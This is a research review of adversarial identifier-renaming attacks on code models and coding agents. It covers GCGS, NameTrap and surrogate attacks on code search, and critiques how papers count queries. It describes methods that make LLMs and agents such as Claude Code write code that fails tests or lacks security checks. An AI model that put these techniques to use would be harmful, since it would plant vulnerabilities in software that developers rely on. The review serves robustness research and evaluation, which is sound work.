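In ALERT's greedy pass, the attacker tests each candidate name on a program that already contains the best names found for earlier variables. In Greedy Cayley Graph Search (GCGS), which Štorek, Gupta and colleagues present in *XOXO*, the attacker instead tests renamings one at a time on the original program, then combines the most damaging ones. GCGS also works on large language models that write code, where no class probability is available. *XOXO* first came out in 2025, and its conference version followed in July 2026.

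### How GCGS combines renamings

Each round has two stages. In the first, the attacker draws a batch of random renamings, applies each one separately to the original program, and queries the victim model once per renaming. If one of them fools the model, the attack ends. Otherwise the attacker records the probability the model gives the correct label after each renaming.

In the second stage, the attacker sorts the recorded renamings from lowest probability to highest and applies them one after another, with a query after each. The attacker skips any renaming whose old or new name already appears in the combination. If the attack still fails, a new round starts with a new batch. The attacker keeps the old measurements, so later combinations can use every renaming tried so far.

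Here is a small example with invented numbers. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, and the first batch produces these results:

| Renaming | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| `buf` to `node` | 0.70 |
| `len` to `width` | 0.75 |
| `buf` to `key` | 0.78 |
| `i` to `row` | 0.82 |

The attacker renames `buf` to `node`, then `len` to `width`. The attacker skips the third renaming, because `buf` already has a new name, and renames `i` instead. If the drops add up exactly, the probability falls to 0.70, then 0.55, then 0.47, which is below 0.5, so a two-class model changes its answer.

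The second stage adds few queries because each identifier can enter the combination only once. For a program with 8 identifiers, that is at most 8 queries per round. If a batch held 60 renamings spread over all 8 identifiers, the attacker would have tried a full combination after 68 queries. With 30 names per identifier, WIR-Random would use 68 queries to rank the identifiers and try names for only the first two.

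The name comes from group theory, where a Cayley graph maps everything that a set of basic operations can produce. Here the basic operations are single renamings and their reversals. The graph describes the search space but has little effect on how the search runs. In principle the attacker could reverse a renaming, but the implementation can't do so within a combination because it never reuses a name already in it.

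For classification tasks, the new names come from the victim model's training set. GCGS can also rename functions, parameters and class members, while ALERT renames only local variables.

### Do the drops add up?

The ranking in the second stage is useful only if renamings that lower the model's confidence separately also lower it together. Write $\alpha(x)$ for the model's confidence on program $x$, and $g_i$ and $g_j$ for two renamings that each reduce it. Štorek and colleagues assume that

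$$\alpha(g_i \cdot g_j(x)) \leq \min\{\alpha(g_i(x)),\ \alpha(g_j(x))\},$$

where $g_i \cdot g_j$ means applying both. This is weaker than saying that the drops add up exactly. In the example, the first two renamings together would satisfy it with any probability of 0.70 or less.

The assumption can fail for a particular program. For example, `node` may lower the probability only because it looks odd next to `len`, and renaming `len` to `width` would stop it from looking odd.

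To test whether combining renamings lowers confidence further, Štorek and colleagues sampled pairs of renamings that each lowered confidence, and compared the confidence after applying both with the lower of the two confidences after applying each alone. A one-tailed t-test gave p-values below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ on two code-generation datasets with open models. This is strong evidence that a second renaming lowers confidence further on average, but it doesn't show by how much, since a tiny effect can produce a tiny p-value if there are enough pairs. Many pairs could also work less well than the better of their two renamings alone. The test didn't cover longer combinations or the classification tasks used to compare GCGS with other attacks.

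### GCGS against four earlier attacks

The victim models in that comparison were CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5+ (110 million parameters), and the tasks were vulnerability detection on Devign and clone detection on BigCloneBench. Štorek and colleagues fine-tuned every model five times with different random seeds and ran every attack on each copy. This is an improvement because few earlier comparisons show how much their results would change on a second run.

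These are the results for CodeBERT. Each cell gives the success rate and then the average queries, with the standard deviation over the five runs:

| Attack | Vulnerability detection | Clone detection |
|---|---|---|
| GCGS | 93.18% ± 5.79; 259 ± 172 | 72.27% ± 5.38; 1,032 ± 106 |
| RNNS | 73.97% ± 6.39; 479 ± 67 | 42.87% ± 4.27; 1,036 ± 66 |
| WIR-Random | 64.82% ± 6.65; 145 ± 11 | 24.76% ± 6.48; 236 ± 15 |
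| ALERT | 62.35% ± 5.92; 732 ± 120 | 19.32% ± 6.15; 2,125 ± 161 |
| MHM | 56.48% ± 9.14; 742 ± 111 | 26.10% ± 8.98; 1,000 ± 85 |

GCGS also had the highest success rate on the other two victim models. RNNS came second in all six cases, trailing by 8 to 29 percentage points.

The query counts are more mixed. On vulnerability detection, GCGS used 31% to 50% fewer queries than RNNS, depending on the victim model. On clone detection, MHM used fewer queries than GCGS against all three victims, and RNNS used fewer against two and nearly the same number against the third.

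WIR-Random used the fewest queries of these five attacks in all six cases. *XOXO* acknowledges this for vulnerability detection on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, but it also holds on CodeT5+, where WIR-Random averaged 134 queries and GCGS 177. On clone detection, GCGS used four to five times as many queries as WIR-Random, and its success rate was 34 to 48 percentage points higher. WIR-Random's low count comes partly from stopping early without success, though for vulnerability detection on CodeBERT it also needed slightly fewer queries per success.

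GCGS's average there is very uncertain. Its standard deviation is 172 queries on an average of 259, so the attack needed far fewer queries on some copies of CodeBERT than on others. With five runs, the standard error is about 77 queries, so the 114-query gap between GCGS and WIR-Random could easily be much smaller or larger. The 28-point gap in success rate is much more certain, since neither attack's success rate varied by more than about 7 points.

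This comparison does not show whether greedy composition explains GCGS's results, because the attacks also differ in where they get their names, which kinds of identifier they rename and when they stop, and no version of GCGS was tested without its second stage. On vulnerability detection, a successful GCGS attack renamed only 1.8 identifiers on average across the three victim models, which means many attacks must have succeeded with a single renaming, before any composition. Clone detection took 2.8 to 4.1 renamings, so composition could have mattered more there.

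GCGS changed less code than the four baselines. Against CodeBERT's vulnerability detector, its altered programs scored 92.83 on CodeBLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how much two programs overlap in text, syntax and data flow. The baselines scored 81.59 to 86.85. CodeBLEU mainly reflects how much of the program changed, and a bizarre new name lowers the score about as much as a sensible one. Štorek and colleagues nonetheless treat GCGS's higher score as a sign of naturalness.

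Retraining the vulnerability detectors on GCGS's own examples helped only CodeT5+, where the attack's success rate fell from 97.76% to 87.42% and the average rose from 177 queries to 444. After retraining, GCGS succeeded on 99.35% of programs with CodeBERT, in only 57 queries on average, and on 99.93% with GraphCodeBERT, in 30. Similar retraining had made MHM and RNNS much less effective, although on other tasks.

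### Learning good names in advance

Random batches contain many useless renamings, so the warm-up variant, GCGS+W, instead uses names that have already worked on similar programs. The attacker needs a sample of such programs, which Štorek and colleagues split into a training part and a validation part. For vulnerability detection they used 1,000 and 100 functions, about 4% of Devign, and kept them out of the data used to fine-tune the victim models.

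The procedure resembles training a model, except that the result is a list of names:

1. Draw random replacement names and try them on the training programs.
2. Compute how far each name lowers the model's confidence on average.
3. Attack the validation programs with the best names and record how well they do.
4. Repeat until the validation results stop improving, then keep the highest-scoring names.

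In the attack itself, the first stage draws from this list. Because the list comes from many programs, it can contain only names that tend to mislead the model in general, whatever they replace. These are the results with and without the warm-up, again as success rate and average queries:

| Task | Victim | GCGS | GCGS+W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 93.18%; 259 | 97.17%; 167 |
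| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 94.11%; 229 | 97.22%; 147 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeT5+ | 97.76%; 177 | 99.89%; 46 |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 72.27%; 1,032 | 80.97%; 728 |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 64.02%; 1,150 | 83.19%; 545 |
| Clone detection | CodeT5+ | 65.34%; 1,078 | 69.04%; 835 |

The average of 46 queries on CodeT5+ is the only case in which either version used fewer queries than WIR-Random. Its standard deviation is 48, so one or two difficult runs probably account for much of the average.

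These averages exclude the warm-up, which took 1.42 to 1.66 million queries per victim for vulnerability detection and 0.97 to 1.29 million for clone detection, or about 14 hours on one graphics card. An attacker would need thousands of target programs before the queries saved exceeded those used in the warm-up. Štorek and colleagues describe the warm-up queries as going to a surrogate model, which would keep them off the victim's servers. The attacker still has to run them, and the names may work less well if the surrogate differs from the victim.

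The gains show that some names mislead a classifier across many programs. A developer could collect these names once and try them on every new version of a model.

### When the victim writes code

A model that writes code produces its output token by token, and many different functions would be correct, so an attacker has no single correct label whose probability they could watch.

Štorek and colleagues use the model's confidence in its own output instead. If the model answers the input $x$ with $n$ tokens, the score is the average log-probability of those tokens:

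$$\alpha(x) = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_n}{n},$$

where $p_1$ is the probability that the model gave to its first token, $p_2$ the probability that it gave to the second token after writing the first, and so on. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have natural logarithms of −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693, which average −0.341. Dividing by the length keeps a long answer from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens.

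A model's confidence in the code it writes is a weaker guide to whether its answer is wrong than a class probability is. When a two-class model's probability for the correct label drops below 0.5, its answer is wrong by definition. Low confidence in a piece of code means only that the model was unsure, possibly between two correct versions. The argument for using the confidence score is that earlier research found that models tend to be more confident when they are right.

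The attacker can compute the score only if the provider returns token probabilities. OpenAI's API returns them for GPT-4.1, but Anthropic's does not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, so Štorek and colleagues attacked Claude with the first stage alone. This stage is a label-only attack, an unguided search that tries random single renamings until the model's code fails a test.

The tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short Python problems with test suites. Each prompt contained one problem to solve and three solved problems that stood in for the surrounding code of a project. The attack changed names in this surrounding code. It succeeded if a model that had solved the problem before the change then wrote code that failed at least one test.

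| Victim | Search | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GCGS | 81.82%; 150 | 40.69%; 233 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Unguided | 92.00%; 145 | 98.42%; 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unguided | 93.73%; 90 | 99.88%; 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GCGS | 97.11%; 65 | 99.88%; 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Unguided | 43.50%; 501 | 73.17%; 228 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | GCGS | 50.63%; 492 | 75.37%; 235 |
| Mean of six open models | Unguided | 74.6%; 272 | 91.4%; 97 |
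| Mean of six open models | GCGS | 79.8%; 252 | 92.6%; 94 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models, so these figures describe systems from late 2024 and early 2025. The figures can't be used to rank the two models, because each was attacked with a different search. GPT-4.1's result on MBPP+ is oddly low compared with its result on HumanEval+, and Štorek and colleagues have no explanation for it.

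The last two rows show the effect of composition on the open models, which were tested with both searches. Composition raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 1 on MBPP+, and it reduced the number of queries by 7% and 3%, respectively. The largest gain in success rate on any model was 8.79 points. Confidence scores therefore help a little, but most of the attack's success on these tasks comes from trying many random names.

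An attack that tries many renamings can have a high success rate even if each one rarely works. If each random renaming had a 1% chance of breaking the model's answer, an attacker who tried 230 of them would succeed about 90% of the time. A success rate of 92% after an average of 145 queries therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary renaming is likely to cause a bug. On Claude, roughly one query in 158 caused a bug on HumanEval+ and one in 76 on MBPP+.

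Some of those failures might have happened without any renaming. Štorek and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 0, but Anthropic warns that its models' output can still vary at that setting. At a temperature of 1, GCGS succeeded against Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on 99.56% of HumanEval+ problems with 70 queries, up from 50.63% with 492 queries at 0. Štorek and colleagues interpret this as the attack getting easier, but a model at a temperature of 1 can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attacker who keeps asking will eventually get a wrong answer. Sending the unchanged prompt just as often would show how much of the increase comes from the renaming.

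These experiments are some of the best evidence that queries cost an attacker money. Yang, Du and Zhang had all attacked models on their own machines. Štorek and colleagues paid for access to GPT-4.1 and found a full comparison too expensive, so they ran only GCGS on it, once in full and five times on samples of the problems. If the averages cover every problem that GPT-4.1 solved before the attack, the full run took about 87,000 queries for these two datasets.

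A harder goal needed many more queries. On CWEval, a set of Python tasks with separate tests for function and security, the code had to keep working but fail a security test. GCGS succeeded on 50% of tasks with GPT-4.1, averaging 4,144 queries. The unguided search succeeded on 40% with Claude, averaging 4,690. Across the open models, the averages ranged from 2,927 to 5,927.

These rates come from very small samples, about six successes out of 12 for GPT-4.1 and four out of 10 for Claude, because the models' initial scores on CWEval are all multiples of 4%, which implies 25 tasks. In the paper's examples, the vulnerable code works but lacks a check that the earlier version had.

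### NameTrap and coding agents

Unlike the models in these tests, a coding agent reads files, edits them and runs tools on its own. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often renamed identifiers in a file led such agents to write one of four chosen types of security flaw. It tested six agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Aider, all running the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

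NameTrap uses another coding agent to pick names that suit the chosen flaw, then checks in a trial run that they work. With these names, the flaw appeared in an average of 31.1% of completions across the six agents, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. Aider was the most susceptible at 56.0%, and the other five ranged from 23.4% to 30.8%.

The rate for the unaltered files was zero only because Chang and colleagues had selected files on which ten completions never produced the flaw. A file can pass that screening and still have a modest chance of producing the flaw in another completion. The random and neutral names are therefore the better baselines, and the effect of the chosen names relative to them was about 19 to 25 percentage points.

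In a further selection step, the attacker kept an altered file only if the flaw had appeared in a trial run. With the agent OpenCode, ten models together yielded just 67 usable files, although each model started with up to 200 candidates, some of which failed the screening. The 31.1% success rate covers only files that had already worked once, so it isn't comparable with the share of all attacked programs that GCGS or ALERT fooled.

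Chang and colleagues don't report an average query count. They allow at most ten attempts per file. Each attempt uses two agent sessions, one to rename the identifiers and one to test the result, so a file takes at most 20 sessions. A session can involve many calls to the underlying model, so this limit can't be converted into a number of queries.

They also ran the attack from *XOXO* on the same four types of flaw, limiting it to 200 queries, and it succeeded only 2.1% of the time. On CWEval, its average query counts had been 15 to 30 times that limit. The result shows that the older attack does badly with few queries, but provides little evidence of how the two attacks would compare under the same query limit.

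Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for secure code lowered the attack's average success rate only from 22.3% to 19.2% over 30 combinations of agent and model. As expected, seven analysis tools also failed to flag the targeted flaws in the renamed files, because those files contained no flaw yet. But Chang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when Bandit or Semgrep, two standard scanners, found the flaw in the finished code, so running both scanners on everything an agent writes would have caught every success they report.

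### Code search through a surrogate model

In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues attack code-search models without querying them during the search for new identifier names. These models turn a search phrase and each piece of code into vectors, then return the code whose vector is closest to the phrase's. The attacker renames identifiers in an unrelated piece of code until it scores as a good match.

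The attacker computes gradients on a small surrogate, usually CodeT5+, and scores replacement tokens much as DAMP does. A second term raises the score of tokens that resemble words in the search phrase. After five rounds, the attacker gives the victim the version with the highest similarity on the surrogate.

Wang and colleagues compared their attack with CodeAttack on 1,000 pairs of search phrases and code, with the commercial model Voyage-code-3 as the victim. On a scale where identical vectors score 100, their attack raised the similarity by an average of 28.0 points and CodeAttack by 5.2. Their attack made about 1,000 calls to the victim, compared with 10.8 million for CodeAttack.

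The surrogate attack calls the victim once per pair, only to check the final result, while CodeAttack calls it 10,800 times because it searches on the victim, so the two counts are not directly comparable. If computing a gradient takes as much compute as two ordinary runs, the surrogate attack's five rounds take about 15 runs of the surrogate per pair, which is still very few. CodeAttack's total also looks unusually high. A search based on it averaged 1,346 queries per program in the benchmark by Wen and colleagues. CodeAttack was designed for classification, so adapting it to code search may have made it less efficient.

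Yefet and colleagues found no significant transfer between models for DAMP, but transfer is strong here. Over 95% of the altered pieces of code that scored higher on the surrogate also scored higher on the other models. This is probably due more to the task than to the attack, because an adapted version of DAMP also transferred here. Code-search models all tend to give higher scores to code that shares words with the search phrase. When Wang and colleagues removed the gradient and relied on similarity to those words, the attack kept 90% of its effect on Nomic-embed-code, a model with 7 billion parameters. An attacker can get most of the benefit without gradients or queries by choosing names that resemble the search phrase.

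The effect on search results depends heavily on the test set-up. Wang and colleagues measured search quality with mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. When they altered 10% of the irrelevant code separately for each search phrase, Voyage-code-3 fell from 87.1 to 9.5. In a more realistic test, 20 search phrases shared one collection of 500 pieces of code, with one altered piece aimed at each phrase. Nomic-embed-code fell only from 81.2 to 66.8, and the right answer appeared in its top five 95% of the time, as often as before.

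The same altered code also misled newer language models that had to pick the function matching a description. With two altered candidates in the list, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on Python fell from 96% to 81%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's from 95% to 79%. The attacker had searched for the names using only CodeT5+, so finding them took no queries to either model.

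## Why the same attack has different query counts in different papers

At least four research groups have run MHM against CodeBERT on clone detection with Java methods from BigCloneBench. MHM's average number of queries differs by a factor of almost two between their papers, and its success rate differs by more than 20 percentage points. ALERT's results on the same task also vary, but in a different way.

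Yang and colleagues tested both searches when they introduced ALERT, Zhang and colleagues when they introduced RNNS, and Du and colleagues in their comparison of five attacks. Štorek and colleagues did so for GCGS in *XOXO*. Each cell gives the success rate and then the average queries:

| Tested by | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 20.05% (MHM-NS); no count | 27.79%; no count |
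| Zhang and colleagues | 39.66%; 972 | 28.67%; 2,155 |
| Du and colleagues | 47.13%; 1,884 | 14.48%; 2,264 |
| Štorek and colleagues | 26.10%; 1,000 | 19.32%; 2,125 |

ALERT has the higher success rate only in its own paper, by Yang and colleagues, where MHM-NS had to choose from ALERT's names. That is also the only one of the four papers in which ALERT used fewer queries, about half as many as MHM-NS on average over six victim models. In the other three, ALERT used more queries than MHM, from 20% more in Du's experiment to over twice as many in Zhang's and Štorek's.

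The three query counts reported for ALERT are within 7% of each other, but its success rate in one paper is twice that in another. For MHM, both the query counts and the success rates differ between papers.

### BeamAttack against ALERT

The ranking of BeamAttack and ALERT also differs between papers. On clone detection with CodeBERT, Du and colleagues found that BeamAttack had a higher success rate than ALERT and used fewer queries. Huang, Sun and Yan ranked it behind ALERT in their tests of ITGen. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Strike, also ranks BeamAttack behind ALERT, with success rates on clone detection of 14.16% and 17.85% respectively, averaged over three victim models.

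This reversal is partly due to ALERT's higher success rates in Duan's experiment. Against CodeGPT on clone detection, ALERT succeeded on 6.59% of programs in Du's experiment and 12.49% in Duan's. Against CodeBERT on code summarization, its success rate was 48.58% in Du's experiment and 62.50% in Duan's. The 62.50% is also higher than the 51.46% that Du and colleagues reported for BeamAttack.

The cause of the difference in query counts remains unclear. The victim models' accuracy doesn't explain it, since Duan and colleagues list the same scores as Du and colleagues for CodeBERT and CodeGPT on clone detection, to two decimal places, and the same BLEU score for CodeBERT's summaries. Both groups also say they used ALERT's recommended settings.

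BeamAttack is also hard to rerun on new data. According to Duan and colleagues, its released code requires a dataset with identifiers already grouped by statement, but doesn't include the program that groups them. They therefore left BeamAttack out of their vulnerability detection tests. A new grouping program could produce different groups, which could change the order in which BeamAttack tries identifiers.

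### Limits and failed attacks

Most of the programs in these experiments survive the attack, so the average depends heavily on when a failed search stops. Du and colleagues allowed MHM 100 iterations with 30 candidates each, or 3,000 queries per program. Štorek and colleagues can't have let most failed MHM attacks run that long. MHM failed on 73.9% of their programs, and if each failure had used 3,000 queries, failures alone would have brought the average to 2,217. The reported average is 1,000, so a failed attack can have used at most

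$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.739} \approx 1{,}353$$

queries on average. This calculation assumes that the average includes failures, which is the natural reading of their definition, the mean number of queries per attack.

A shorter search would also explain part of MHM's lower success rate in Štorek's experiment, but probably not all of it. WIR-Random's success rate was also lower there, at 24.76% compared with 35.00% in Du's, although its average query count hardly changed (236 and 248).

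If a paper leaves failures out of the average, the effect can be just as large. Suppose every failed MHM attack in Du's experiment used all 3,000 queries. The successful ones must then have averaged

$$\frac{1{,}884 - 0.5287 \times 3{,}000}{0.4713} \approx 633$$

queries. The same experiment would give an average of 1,884 with failures and 633 without them.

Papers don't always make clear which average they report. Duan and colleagues divide the total number of queries by the number of programs attacked, but Zhang and colleagues define theirs as the average number of queries "for one input code", which could mean either average.

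The average of 2,155 queries that Zhang's paper reports for ALERT almost certainly includes failed attacks. In Yang's experiment, ALERT's greedy pass produced 83% of its successes on this task. That pass takes about 250 queries for a program with 8 variables. If the average covered only successful attacks, the other 17% would have needed nearly 12,000 queries each, about four times ALERT's limit for such a program.

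MHM's figures in the same paper are harder to explain if failed attacks all run to the same limit. Zhang and colleagues reused the earlier attacks' source code, so the attacks may not all count queries the same way.

Some attacks also stop before trying every candidate name. The search in Strike's renaming stage ends after two consecutive rounds without improvement. On a program with 8 identifiers and 30 candidates for each, a full search takes 1,080 queries, but if the first two rounds bring no improvement, the search ends after 240 + 210 = 450. ALERT has no such rule, and its genetic algorithm runs until it succeeds or completes its last round.

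Yang and colleagues set MHM's limit at 100 iterations based on a trial on vulnerability detection. A different limit might have been better for clone detection, where attacks succeed less often.

### Names and identifiers

"MHM" also covers attacks with different supplies of names, from ALERT's own candidates in MHM-NS to words drawn at random from a dictionary.

Differences in the names available to the attacks may also explain some of the difference between Du's results and Štorek's. MHM and WIR-Random, which both use random names, succeeded less often in Štorek's experiment than in Du's, while ALERT, which gets its names from a language model, succeeded more often. If the victim models had simply been harder to fool, all three success rates should have fallen. Different lists of random names could explain this pattern, but so could chance or other differences in settings.

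A wider choice of names can raise or lower the query count. When Zhang and colleagues removed RNNS's limits on the length and similarity of new names, its average query count on authorship attribution with CodeBERT fell by more than half. On clone detection, also with CodeBERT, the average rose from 666 to 956, while the success rate rose only from 46.50% to 50.66%.

The count also depends on which identifiers an attack may rename. ALERT's limit is 351 queries per variable for a program with two or more variables, so a version that also renamed two functions could use up to 702 more queries on a program where the attack fails.

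Yang and colleagues also had to extend MHM, because the original could rename variables only in C. BigCloneBench is in Java, so all the MHM results in the first table come from modified versions of the attack.

Query counts also depend on which rewrites and programs a paper excludes. Duan and colleagues discard rewrites that don't parse before querying the victim, so those rewrites don't add to the count. They also count a Strike attack as successful only if the final program passes their automatic checks, which can lower the success rate without changing the number of queries. For summarisation, they attack only programs whose original summary scores above 0. Otherwise, a program whose summary already scored 0 could count as a success after a single query.

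### Different copies of the same model

Each group fine-tunes its own CodeBERT or reuses someone else's, and attacks can fool one copy more easily than another trained in the same way. Across the five copies of CodeBERT that *XOXO* tested on clone detection, the standard deviation of the success rate was 9.0 percentage points for MHM and 6.2 for ALERT. ALERT's success rates in Du's and Zhang's papers are both within about 1.5 standard deviations of the *XOXO* average, so differences between copies could account for much of the variation in ALERT's reported success rates.

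Random variation can't account for the difference in MHM's query counts. Du's average of 1,884 queries is more than ten standard deviations above Štorek's 1,000, with a standard deviation of only 85. It is much more likely that the two papers used different limits.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how easily a model is fooled. The GraphCodeBERT clone detectors in Yang's, Zhang's and Štorek's papers all have an accuracy of about 97.3%, but ALERT succeeded on 7.96% of programs in Yang's paper, 10.40% in Zhang's and 21.02% in Štorek's. The standard deviation in Štorek's experiment was 2.89 points, so the random seed alone is unlikely to explain the higher rate there.

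Štorek and colleagues also sampled 400 clone detection pairs, while the other papers used 4,000. With CodeBERT, about 360 of the 400 were eligible for attack. For a success rate near 20%, a sample of 360 has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so sampling contributes less to the disagreement than the choice of seed does.

The dataset can affect the query count even more than the copy of the model does. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, ALERT averaged 732 queries in Štorek's paper, 1,080 in Zhang's and 2,719 in Du's. The first two groups used Devign, where ALERT succeeded on more than half of the programs. Du's group used the OWASP test suite, where it succeeded on 4.23%, so nearly every search ran to the end.

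### Batches and repeated queries

Even with the same names and limits, the query count depends on how the software sends queries. Yang and colleagues describe ALERT's greedy pass in two ways. In the printed algorithm, the attacker tests one candidate name at a time and stops at the first that works. In the text, the attacker makes a list of altered programs, sends them all to the victim model and then checks whether any succeeded.

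If the third of 30 names fools the model, an attack that tries names one at a time takes 3 queries, and one that sends all 30 in a batch takes 30. Batching is usually faster on a graphics card, which is a good reason to use it despite the higher count. MHM-NS appears to work in batches too, judging by the log in Yang's code repository.

Query counts also differ because some software repeats queries that the victim model has already answered. Suppose a program has one variable and 30 candidate names, and ALERT's greedy pass has tried them all without success. The genetic algorithm then runs for at least ten rounds with 64 chromosomes each. This adds at least 640 queries, although the program has only 31 possible versions and the victim model has already classified them all. Software that stored the earlier answers would need no further queries.

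RNNS can also repeat queries, because it can try the same 60 names for a variable in all six rounds. If there are 8 variables and no name helps for any of them, storing the model's answers would cut the total from 3,008 queries to 608.

Zhang and colleagues report an average of 666 queries for RNNS on clone detection with CodeBERT, while Štorek and colleagues report 1,036. The success rates are similar (46.50% and 42.87%). The difference in queries could come from storing the model's answers and reusing them for repeated programs, from a different query limit, or from an average that excludes failed attacks. A paper could settle the matter by stating whether its count includes repeated programs.

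### Queries per success

Queries per success take both published figures into account. The results below are for clone detection with CodeBERT. The first three columns of figures come from Štorek and colleagues, and the last comes from the same calculation on the results of Du and colleagues:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Queries per success | Queries per success, Du |
|---|---|---|---|---|
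| WIR-Random | 24.76% | 236 | 953 | 708 |
| GCGS | 72.27% | 1,032 | 1,428 | not tested |
| RNNS | 42.87% | 1,036 | 2,417 | not tested |
| MHM | 26.10% | 1,000 | 3,831 | 3,998 |
| ALERT | 19.32% | 2,125 | 10,999 | 15,632 |

GCGS, RNNS and MHM have almost the same average query count, but MHM, the oldest of the three, needs the most queries per success, 2.7 times as many as GCGS.

The two papers also agree better here than in the first table. MHM's averages differ by 88%, but its queries per success differ by only 4%. This would happen if Du and colleagues had let MHM search for longer and it had kept succeeding at about the same rate. WIR-Random, MHM and ALERT come in the same order in both papers.

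However, WIR-Random comes first partly because it stops early. An attack that fools only the easiest programs and quickly gives up on the rest will look cheap. Suppose a search would fool 25 out of 100 programs after 10 queries each and another 25 after 1,500 each, and would never fool the other 50. The result depends on where the researchers set the limit:

| Limit per program | Success rate | Average queries | Queries per success |
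|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 40 | 160 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 1,378 | 2,755 |

Both rows describe the same search. The longer run succeeds on every program that the shorter run does and on 25 more, but it uses 17 times as many queries per success.

When comparing two different attacks, it helps to calculate the number of queries per additional success. GCGS used 796 more queries per program than WIR-Random and succeeded on an additional 47.5% of the programs, so each additional success took about 1,675 queries. WIR-Random used fewer, 953 per success, but it had already finished its search on the programs it failed to fool. Running it again with new random names might fool some of them, and neither paper reports how many queries that would take.

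### Giving every attack the same budget

A fairer comparison would give every attack the same number of queries per program and report the share of programs it fools. Write $S(b)$ for the share fooled within $b$ queries. If the limit is $B$ and failed attacks use all of it, then

$$\text{average queries} = \sum_{b=0}^{B-1} \left[1 - S(b)\right],$$

because each program that is still unsolved after $b$ queries needs at least one more. Raising the limit therefore raises the average for any attack that still has unsolved programs. Comparing $S(b)$ at the same $b$ avoids this problem. In the example above, $S(50)$ is 25% whether the researchers stop the search at 50 queries or 2,000.

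An attacker who can send only 250 queries about each program needs to compare the attacks' success rates within that limit. The average query counts for WIR-Random and GCGS don't show these rates, because GCGS may find many of its successes early or only after a thousand queries.

Few papers report results at a fixed budget. Among the black-box comparisons, *HogVul* comes closest, giving each attack total budgets of 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 queries. But a total budget is shared among many programs, so an attack that stops early on one program has more queries left for the others. A total budget therefore favours early stopping just as queries per success does, since the expected number of successes is roughly the budget divided by the queries per success. At the rates in Štorek's results, 5,000 queries would give about five successes with WIR-Random, three or four with GCGS and probably none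 with ALERT.

Yefet and colleagues gave the random baselines as many trials as the gradient attack in their white-box experiments on DAMP. In *NameTrap*, Chang and colleagues capped the attack from *XOXO* at 200 queries but measured their own attack in agent sessions, so the two attacks didn't have the same budget.

Most of these attacks stop at the first success, so researchers can measure success at several budgets without extra queries by recording when each success occurs. A run with a limit of 3,000 queries, for example, also gives the success rates at 100, 250 and 1,000. However, an attack that plans its search around its limit would need a separate run for each budget. Yang's trial of MHM recorded successes by iteration, but its one published result is for 100 iterations. That corresponds to 3,000 queries and doesn't show the success rate at smaller budgets.

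### When a warm-up pays off

A budget per program still leaves out queries made beforehand. The warm-up for GCGS is the best case to examine because Štorek and colleagues report its cost. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, learning good names in advance lowered the average from 259 queries to 167, saving 92 per program. The warm-up took 1,567,139 queries, so it pays for itself after

$$\frac{1{,}567{,}139}{92} \approx 17{,}000$$

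programs. Devign's test set has 2,732 functions, of which this CodeBERT classified about 1,695 correctly. Spread over those, the warm-up adds about 925 queries per program, for a total of 1,092. That is more than four times the average for GCGS without a warm-up.

The same calculation for all six victims shows large differences between tasks:

| Task | Victim | Queries saved per program | Programs needed to break even |
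|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 92 | 17,000 |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 82 | 17,300 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeT5+ | 131 | 12,700 |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 304 | 3,900 |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 605 | 1,600 |
| Clone detection | CodeT5+ | 243 | 5,300 |

The warm-up used more queries than it saved on every test set in the experiment. For clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, it would have saved at least as many as it used if the experiment had used the full set of 4,000 pairs.

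These numbers are rough, especially for vulnerability detection. With CodeBERT, the standard deviation over five runs was 172 queries without the warm-up and 45 with it. If the runs were independent, the reduction of 92 queries has a standard error of about 80. A reduction one standard error larger would put the break-even point near 9,000 programs, and one standard error smaller would put it above 100,000. The calculation also ignores the warm-up's 4-percentage-point increase in success rate, which may make it worthwhile even below the break-even point.

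All of this assumes that the warm-up queries go to the victim. Štorek and colleagues say these queries go to "the surrogate model on which it is trained". If the surrogate is a separate model, the attacker saves 92 victim queries per program, starting with the first, but needs labelled programs to train the surrogate.

The rest of the paper suggests that the warm-up was run on the victim models themselves. Štorek and colleagues list the warm-up costs under the names of the three victim models, don't describe training any surrogates, and say that GCGS uses only feedback from the target and needs no surrogate. If they did use the victims, the break-even figures remain valid, but the experiment doesn't show how many queries an attacker with a separate surrogate would save.
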